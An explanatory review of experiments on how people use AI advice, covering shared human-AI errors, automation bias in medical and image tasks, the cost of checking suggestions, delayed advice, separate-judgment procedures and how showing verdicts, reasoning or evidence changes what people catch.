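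People and language models also share errors. Xu and colleagues report that in the GPT-5-mini experiment, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, compared with about 15% if their errors had been unrelated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were strongly correlated on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and more weakly on predictions about social science studies.

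In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models filled in blanks that required everyday reasoning, and they often succeeded and failed on the same items. For example, both tended to miss an item whose answer was that some soup gets "colder". The mistakes were also very consistent across language models. If that holds for other tasks, a person who checks one model's answer against a second model's may often get the same wrong answer twice.

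### An experiment with camera-trap images

Bondi and colleagues also tested what happens when people see the model's answer. They designed their system to classify easy images itself and defer to a person when its score suggested that the person would be more reliable, which would happen on about 1% of images. The experiment used 80 of these deferred images, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect "animal" and "no animal" predictions, so the model was right on half.

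The 198 online participants first practiced on ten images with AI assistance, nine of which the AI got right. They then judged all 80 test images, 20 under each of four conditions:

- no message about the AI
- a message that the AI had deferred
- the AI's prediction
- both the prediction and the message that the AI had deferred

The researchers varied which images appeared in each condition, so they could compare accuracy on the same images with and without the prediction. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred on every image.

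On images the AI got right, seeing only the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with seeing no message. On images the AI got wrong, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is significantly below the 50% people would get by guessing. In the other three conditions, accuracy on the images the AI got wrong averaged 50.6%.

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised overall accuracy from 58.4% with no message to 61.9%. Accuracy was about 56% when people saw only the AI's prediction and about 59% when they saw both, as calculated from the published averages. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they inferred that an image was difficult, but the study did not measure effort or time. They also caution that the deferral message may not help with other tasks.

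Seeing the AI's prediction raised participants' agreement with it by 11.6 points when they were unsure of their own answers and by 4.5 points when they were confident. Relying more on advice when unsure is sensible, but it gives little protection when the AI is wrong on the same images that people are unsure about.

### How equal openness produces unequal effects

Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than right ones raised it. This pattern can appear even when people are equally open to good and bad advice, though Bondi and colleagues describe it as people being more easily swayed by bad advice.

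Advice can only change the answers of people who would otherwise disagree with it. On an AI-right case, those are the people who would have been wrong. On an AI-wrong case with two options, they are the people who would have been right. If the same share of them switches in both situations, then

gain on AI-right cases = adoption rate × share who would have been wrong

loss on AI-wrong cases = adoption rate × share who would have been right

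Without any message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of AI-right images and 44.9% of AI-wrong images. So 30.4% were wrong on the AI-right images and could gain from the prediction, while 55.1% were right on the AI-wrong images and could lose from it. An adoption rate of 16% gives

gain = 0.16 × 30.4 = 4.9 points

loss = 0.16 × 55.1 = 8.8 points

The observed changes were +5.1 and −8.7. The 16% is calculated from the published figures, and Bondi and colleagues do not report it. It is a net rate because it assumes that nobody moves away from the AI's answer after seeing it.

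The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. People agreed with the AI on 44.9% of the images it got wrong, which means they were right on 55.1% of them, but a separate comparison puts their accuracy at 50.5% on those images and 66.3% on the images the AI got right. With the accuracies from that comparison as baselines, the adoption rate is about 15% for right predictions and 17% for wrong ones. The rates are still close, so there is little sign that wrong predictions were more persuasive.

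In this calculation, shared difficulty does not explain why wrong advice lowers accuracy more than correct advice raises it. People scored 66.3% on images the AI got right and 50.5% on images it got wrong, so an adoption rate of 16% produces a gain of 5.4 points and a loss of 8.1. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's and they had scored 58.4% on both kinds of image, the same rate would have produced a gain of 6.7 points and a loss of 9.3. The loss exceeds the gain by 2.7 points in both cases. Shared difficulty lowers people's accuracy on the images the AI gets wrong, but it also leaves fewer correct answers for bad advice to overturn. The loss is larger because people were better than chance to begin with, so wrong advice could overturn more answers than correct advice could fix.

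Later experiments allow the same calculation. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students to classify 21 images of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind the eardrum. Participants diagnosed the images alone and then again with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities to favor the correct diagnosis on 18 images and an incorrect one on three. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on those 18 images and fell from 41% to 25% on the other three.

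The table shows how well a single adoption rate fits each experiment. The tutoring figures are for the display with only the AI's verdict.

| Task and group | Could gain (wrong unaided, AI-right cases) | Could lose (right unaided, AI-wrong cases) | Single adoption rate | Predicted changes | Observed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap images | 30.4% | 55.1% | 16% | +4.9, −8.8 | +5.1, −8.7 |
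| Praise, tutors | 25.1% | 48.4% | 26% | +6.5, −12.6 | +4.5, −14.4 |
| Praise, lay people | 22.3% | 46.4% | 45% | +10.0, −20.9 | +8.9, −21.9 |
| Eardrums, physicians and students | 33% | 41% | 43% | +14.2, −17.6 | +16, −16 |

The fit is worst for the tutors, whose results imply that they accepted 18% of the correct verdicts they would have disagreed with and 30% of the incorrect ones. In the eardrum results, the implied rate is higher for correct suggestions (about 48%) than for incorrect ones (39%). People also switched to correct advice more often than to incorrect advice in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined. Unequal gains and losses do not by themselves show that people find an AI's mistakes especially convincing.

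By the same arithmetic, assistance should help most when people make many errors that the AI does not share. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and disagreed with the AI on 499 of them. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of the disagreements, and 96% of the recommendations they accepted were correct. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had contradicted the clinician's first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46.

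### Giving right and wrong advice on the same cases

In most experiments, including the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, the AI is right on some cases and wrong on others, so the quality of its advice varies with the difficulty of the case. To separate the two, researchers can randomly assign people to receive right or wrong advice on the same case. Any difference in accuracy between the groups must then come from the advice.

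In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose the same eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for the other two, which were chosen at random for each participant. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI.

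Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Where the advice supposedly came from made no significant difference. When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

The difficulty of the X-ray still mattered. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy on all eight X-rays, but especially on two where the abnormality was in a part of the chest that readers often overlook. On another, people did fairly well whichever advice they saw. People who might have missed an abnormality anyway are presumably less likely to notice that the advice omits it too.

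A later trial found a similar effect with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on the 2025 trial described earlier, in which two groups of AI-trained physicians, 44 in total, worked on the same six cases. The group whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. The groups differed even though only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

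Neither experiment had an unaided baseline, so neither can separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

People's accuracy without the AI already reflects how hard the cases are, including whatever fooled the AI. In the experiment by Hedman and colleagues, accuracy on the images the AI got wrong fell from 41% to 25% after people saw its answers. Shared difficulty cannot explain that drop, because the images were the same. The gap in accuracy between images the AI got right and those it got wrong also grew by 32 points, from 26 to 58. Participants did see every image a second time, which could have changed some answers, and the figures for the AI's errors depend on only three images. But a second look alone seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 16 points on the images the AI got right and lower it by 16 on those it got wrong.

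*AISIM* (2025) compared the diagnoses of radiologists and general practitioners with and without an AI tool. When the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds of a participant's diagnosis matching the AI's were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.8). If participants and the AI had made the same mistakes independently, the odds would have been about the same with and without the tool.

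Losses of this kind are common in medicine. In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners' accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions fell by 24 points after they saw incorrect advice from a fictitious AI, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice, and many of them found that incorrect advice reduced diagnostic performance.

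### Mistaking shared evidence for a second opinion

Shared evidence can cause mistakes even when people give an AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. The standard for a correct answer was the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

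The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The AI's predictions produced no average improvement because their gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who were already confident that nothing was there. These results show which cases assistance made worse, but they don't quite compare cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, since a probability of 40% is neither right nor wrong in itself.

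Agarwal and colleagues tested several models of how the radiologists combined the two sources. The best one was

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an abnormality. The AI's evidence is how far its prediction would shift the log-odds for someone who had not seen the X-ray. An ideal decision-maker would remove from the AI's evidence whatever their own reading already covered, then give the remaining evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight and did not remove the overlap.

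For example, suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 30%. If neither has any other evidence, the AI has added no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. Someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 62%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 40%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although an ideal decision-maker would have lowered them.

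Underweighting the AI cannot cause this harm alone, because a person who reacts too weakly still moves in the right direction, but ignoring the overlap can move them in the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting cases by what their theory predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.095 where ignoring the overlap should have been harmless and rose by 0.042 where it should have moved them in the wrong direction. The researchers also considered whether radiologists might be reluctant to rule out an abnormality, perhaps because of legal liability. That would not explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI confidently predicted no abnormality.

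*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when this mistake makes assistance worse than none. For a person who ignores the overlap, the expected squared error is

error with AI = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Here τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence, T is the combined precision of the person's prior knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence, and λ measures the overlap. If all three precisions equal 1, a person working alone has an expected error of 0.50. An AI with no overlap reduces it to 0.33, but one that duplicates the person's evidence (λ = 1) raises it to 0.56, because the person takes the AI's agreement as confirmation when it only repeats what they already knew. In this example, the AI's help increases the expected error once λ exceeds 0.75.

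In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, discussed training people to combine probabilities better as one possible remedy. But people misuse AI predictions for different reasons. In a separate experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that rated a statement 95% likely to be true, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. The radiologists gave about the right weight to their own readings but too little to the AI's predictions.

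Moehring also suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate alone. Prompting an existing language model to do this does not seem to be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tested prompts that told models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human's reasoning or their own, or to rely on different information. The models' errors remained positively correlated with people's in all but one case. The exception was contrarian reasoning about the social science studies, where the improvement was still small because people's predictions were already much better than the model's.

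## The cost of checking a ready answer

A person judging a used car's price alone has to study the photographs and technical details to reach an answer. If the AI's answer is already on the screen, they can respond without studying anything, but the work they skip might have shown them that the AI was wrong. Unlike shared difficulty, this explanation also covers errors that people would easily have avoided alone.

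Sometimes people still examine the case themselves, but the answer they have already seen biases their judgment towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who reads "Overpriced" first may examine the whole listing and still give more weight to the high mileage than to the new engine. In other cases people choose not to check, because they expect to gain too little from it. A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to check but does not remove the anchor. Hiding the answer until people have judged for themselves removes the anchor and makes them examine the case. Neither remedy helps people who examine a case carefully and still can't see what is wrong.

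### When checking pays

For someone who wants to avoid costly mistakes without wasting effort, checking an answer is worthwhile when

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds the error × cost of an accepted error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 1 minute, accepting a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, and a check finds half of the errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes, less than the time it takes. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves 2 minutes. Checking therefore saves time overall only when the error rate is above 10%. Under these assumptions, it is sensible never to check an AI that is right 95% of the time.

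The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the loss from an accepted error is 200, checking is worthwhile once the AI is wrong more than 1% of the time. If the AI's errors fall on cases that people also find hard, and a check catches only a quarter of them, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. Checks can also lead people to reject right answers. If that happens in 2% of checks on right answers, with a loss of 20 each time, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 13%.

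Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely that particular answer is to be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, too few to justify checking every answer. If all of its errors are among the fifth of its answers that look odd, those answers are wrong 25% of the time and are worth checking. Someone who can't tell which answers look odd has to check all of them or none.

### Mazes, highlighted paths and bonuses

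Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way. They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who worked out which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored in pilot tests. Participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, which included some AI mistakes.

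Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

Without the path, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the path made no difference in easy mazes and no clear difference in medium ones, but in hard mazes it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. This is probably because people can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can trace a path through it, whereas in a 50-by-50 maze tracing a path is far less work than searching for the exit. Another group saw the path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which they had to map onto the maze themselves. The written path did not reduce over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion alone.

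In a small exploratory experiment, 15 people saw the part of the path beyond the wall in blue, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, for a total of 45 decisions, so the true rate of following them could still be several percent. People apparently reject an error once it is obvious, though in other settings some have looked at data that contradicted an automated aid and followed the aid anyway. This kind of marking is also hard to provide in practice, because a system that could mark its own mistakes this reliably could usually avoid making them.

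These results do not fully show whether people missed the AI's errors because they were unwilling to check or because they were unable to find them. A harder maze takes more effort to check, but it also makes a check less likely to succeed. Varying the bonus is a better test because a larger bonus does not make a maze easier to solve. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes, earning $0.01 for each correct answer in one half and $0.50 in the other. They over-relied on the AI less when the bonus was larger, so they could have caught some of the errors they accepted when it was $0.01.

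The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus as with the large one, and about 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. Making suggestions easier to check therefore reduced wrong acceptances more than making the bonus 50 times as large.

The checking rule may explain why the one-cent bonus did so little. At the study's pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a participant's time was worth about a third of a cent per second. If participants expected one suggestion in five to be wrong, a check that always worked would earn them, on average, 0.2 cents with the small bonus, worth about 0.6 seconds of their time, and 10 cents with the large one, worth about 30 seconds. Participants also had motives other than money. Those in the earlier experiments rejected some wrong suggestions without a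 bonus, and a few people said they enjoyed the mazes.

In the last experiment, 76 people chose between working for 100 credits with the suggestion alone and working for fewer with the suggested path. They gave up more credits for help that saved them more work: about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

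It is unclear how far this applies to other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to test similar ideas with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early when no large effect appeared. They suspect that participants skimmed five paragraphs almost as easily as one. They may be right, but then the evidence for the theory comes from a task chosen to suit it. A path through a maze also shows conclusively whether the answer is right, which an explanation of a diagnosis or a price seldom does.

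### Advice on questions the model gets wrong

People can also admit that they don't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in writing, and the researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

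In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could ask for the model's answer declined 3% of the time. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, people got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% with it. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong guess doesn't lower accuracy, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 on a 100-point scale without AI and 75.9 with it.

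The scoring may exaggerate the loss a little. For a question about which vehicle a character drives, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct. A vague guess would therefore have counted as right, while copying the model's more specific "Fiat 500" would presumably have been wrong.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money makes people more careful. Some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The last experiment is the most informative because the advice appeared automatically, so people could not avoid seeing it by choosing not to ask.

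| Last experiment | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% |
| AI advice, no payment | 1% | 7% |
| AI advice, payment | 7% | 14% |

Payment did not improve accuracy among people without AI, so trying harder did not help them remember the films. Among people with AI advice, payment doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%. Paid and unpaid participants saw the same kind of advice, so the paid ones must have been more willing to reject it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. The improvement supports this, but payment recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with advice. The remaining loss could come from anchoring, trust in the model, or stakes too small to matter.

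Participants would have done better to decline to answer. Under these payments, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. If the table's figures are shares of all six questions, participants with advice gave wrong answers 79% of the time and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, while those without advice lost less than a cent. But someone who thought the model was usually right would have expected to gain by answering.

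These experiments show how vulnerable people are when a model fails, but not whether using AI makes them more or less accurate overall, because the researchers removed nearly all the questions on which AI could have helped. If a model failed in this way on 10% of someone's questions, an 18-point loss on those would lower their overall accuracy by 1.8 points, before counting any gain on the other 90%. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered the other film questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked failed on the one about the vehicle. It is also unknown whether an AI that is usually right would reduce people's "I don't know" responses as much. If it did, many of the answers they gave instead would be correct.

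*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much a chatbot's right answers help people and how much its wrong answers hurt them. Participants solved reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. With effects of that size, access to a chatbot would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

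Wharton Executive Education (2026), describing the same research, reports that people were also far more likely to override wrong advice when they were rewarded for accuracy and learned the true answer after each problem. Because participants received both together, the result does not show which one mattered. A reward gives people more to lose by accepting an error, while feedback can show them that the AI is wrong more often than they thought. Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice reduced accuracy even with both.

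### Delaying the advice

If anchoring is the problem, people should catch more errors when they look at a case before they see the AI's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's answers came from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

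In their first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When people had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly worse if the AI was right and somewhat better if it was wrong, though the improvement on its own was not statistically significant. People seem to have asked when they were unsure, and they then followed the verdict more often than when it appeared automatically.

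A second experiment always showed the verdict but, for some pairs, offered a similarity rating only on request. People asked for the rating on 12.0% of pairs where the verdict was right and 19.9% where it was wrong, which suggests that they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. But checking the rating did not help them much. People who asked for it were less accurate than people who did not when the verdict was right, and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. The verdict came from the same similarity calculation, with anything above 60% counting as a match, so the rating could not provide independent evidence of a mistake.

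Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well. In one condition, 86 people saw the verdict with the photographs. In another, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published rates.

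| | AI-right pairs | AI-wrong pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Advice shown with the photographs | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Final answer after delayed advice | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

When the advice came later, people rejected correct advice less often (4.01% of all decisions, down from 5.58%) but ended up agreeing with the AI's errors more often (2.82%, up from 2.12%). The researchers report that acceptances of incorrect advice fell to 0.9%, but that figure leaves out another 1.92% of decisions in which people made the same mistake as the AI from the start and therefore saw no advice.

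Kokje and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on AI-wrong pairs to these shared mistakes, but people who see the advice immediately can also make them on their own. The table suggests a different cause. People's first answers were right on 74.4% of the AI-wrong pairs, but they then abandoned 16% of those correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Accuracy with immediate advice was only 2.7 points below that of the first answers. These figures show little sign of anchoring, although they come from only nine AI-wrong pairs.

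People who had already made their own judgment were reasonably good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. That is a d′ of about 1.2, compared with about 0.4 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined. They still rejected 41% of the corrections they needed. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a University of Milano-Bicocca summary of an experiment on advice-taking, attributes such reluctance to people giving their own judgment too much weight and finding it hard to apply what they know about an adviser's general quality to a single decision.

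### Keeping the two judgments separate

Another approach is never to show people the AI's answer. In Berger and colleagues' version, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. No one in the study worked this way; the researchers simulated the procedure by pairing unaided decisions from their ten datasets.

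Accuracy with the tree was 4.45 percentage points higher overall than when people were shown the AI's advice. It was 10.4 points higher in cases where the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower in cases where the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with the tree was also 17.2 points lower than when people worked alone.

The loss occurs because, with two options, the tree can overrule a wrong AI only if both people are right. In the earlier 100-case example, people working alone are right on half of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, so two people with unrelated errors would both be right on a quarter of them, or five cases. On the 80 cases the AI gets right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. The tree would get about 78 of the 100 cases right, compared with 66 for one person alone, but it would catch half as many of the AI's errors.

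The tie-breakers' decisions also help show whether people miss errors because they can't see them or because they don't try. The tie-breakers could not be anchored by the AI's answer or use it to save effort. Yet when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, they rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. This figure is not comparable to the 80% for people who saw advice, because those people had already found the right answer, while the tie-breakers started without one.

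Signal detection gives a fairer comparison because it separates how well people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (d′) from how readily they side with it (c, where lower values mean more readily). In disagreements, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.3. People who saw the advice had a d′ of 0.4 and a c of 0.6. The tree's advantage therefore came almost entirely from siding with the AI more often. In these tasks, people seem to miss the AI's errors mostly because they cannot recognize them, even when they do the work themselves.

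That conclusion needs some caution because people working alone may not try hard. Many of the decisions came from paid online participants who did not know they were settling a disagreement. A real tie-breaker who knew that a colleague and an AI had reached different answers might check more carefully. The maze bonuses and the payments for film questions both show that people sometimes accept errors they could have rejected if they had more reason to try.

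Separate judgments also take more labor. The tree needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and when the first person and the AI make the same error, it doesn't send the case for another look. Evidence-only assistance, which gives people the sources an AI found but not its verdict, might take less labor and still keep them from skipping the work.

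## How verdicts, reasons and evidence affect what people catch

A third explanation for missed errors is that the same material can make both correct and incorrect answers convincing. People can therefore read everything an AI shows them, think about it carefully, and still accept a wrong answer. For example, a paragraph about a used car's high mileage is as easy to write in support of an unfair price as a fair one.

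What an AI displays can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones only if it tends to differ between the two. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and gives a fluent explanation with 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer with a fluent explanation is then about 81% likely to be right, barely more than before. A contradiction would be far more informative. If 1% of the explanations for right answers contradict themselves and 25% of those for wrong answers do, an answer with a contradictory explanation is about 86% likely to be wrong. People who are swayed by fluency and overlook contradictions will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

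### Nine ways to show a fact-check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test of this. The researchers used 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. Trained raters had labeled each one accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. It did this 50 times per sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it as its confidence.

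The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and online workers without AI were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the workers. An efficient system would leave those sentences to people, so the researchers looked for how best to help people judge them. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without AI, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. All ten could search the web.

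The table shows the main results for the 280 sentences. The paper does not state the two figures marked "about", which are calculated from its other results.

| What people saw | AI-right cases | AI-wrong cases | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
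| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% | – |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change | 68.7% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict together raised their accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only three in five of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing only the evidence (the search results and quotations) raised accuracy by 8.0 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

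Without help, people's answers matched the AI's verdict, which they had not seen, on 71.3% of the cases the AI got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.85 and their response bias (c) about −0.1. With reasoning and verdicts, d′ was only slightly higher, at about 0.95, but c fell to about −0.6, so people mainly became more willing to agree with the AI. With evidence alone, d′ rose to about 1.2 and c changed little, so people seem to have become better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

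The overall gain from evidence-only assistance is encouraging but not conclusive. Its p-value was 0.023, and it was the only significant gain among nine displays. If none of the displays had any effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in five. The loss from showing reasoning and verdicts together is much more certain, with p-values below 0.001.

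It is harder to say which part of the output misled people. Jain and colleagues report over-reliance when the display combined the overall verdict with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it showed the verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. The estimates for these two groups differ less clearly. On the log-odds scale, the verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy on cases the AI got wrong by 0.36, which was just significant. The displays that the researchers count as free of over-reliance lowered it by 0.17 to 0.34, which was not significant. The estimated effect was negative for all six displays that included a verdict or reasoning.

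Every form of assistance made people slower than working unaided. This suggests that they did not accept wrong verdicts mainly to save themselves work, since seeing a verdict should then have made them faster. They did not just copy the answer, though they may have spent the extra time reading the AI's case instead of checking it.

Offering people more money for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. In a further comparison, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This raised unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw reasoning and verdicts still got only about 40% of those cases right. A larger bonus had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but there a careful check would reveal the error, whereas someone who reads a fact-check carefully may find nothing obviously wrong with it.

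### What counts as a wrong case when nobody sees the verdict

People in the evidence-only group never saw a verdict to accept or reject. For them, an AI-wrong case is a sentence about which the fact-checker reached the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations behind a wrong conclusion may still be sound and useful. For example, a fact-checker could find a page with the correct date of a battle and then misread it. People who saw only the page would have good evidence without the misreading they would find in the fact-checker's reasoning.

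The finding that evidence "does not hurt when the AI is wrong" covers both cases where the AI found the right material but drew the wrong conclusion and cases where the material itself was misleading or incomplete. Showing people only the evidence should work well in the first kind of case, but there is no reason to expect it to protect them in the second. The study did not grade the evidence separately from the verdict, so we can't tell how often each occurred.

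### Practice and the later results

In a later wave of experiments with the same pool of workers, showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, which was 74.1% unaided. Showing them the full output with confidence lowered it to 70.0%. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

Some of that harm follows from the workers' improvement, since people who are right more often have less to gain from the AI's right verdicts and more to lose from its wrong ones. If unaided accuracy had risen equally on AI-right and AI-wrong cases, and people had switched to the AI's verdict as readily as before, the effect of the full output with confidence would have gone from a gain of about 1.5 points to a loss of about 1 point. The observed loss was 4.1 points, so something else probably changed.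 The paper does not report these later results separately for AI-right and AI-wrong cases, which might have shown what else changed.

The researchers attribute the higher unaided accuracy to practice, since many workers had by then done this or similar tasks for other teams. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign anyone to practice, and less able workers may have dropped out between waves.

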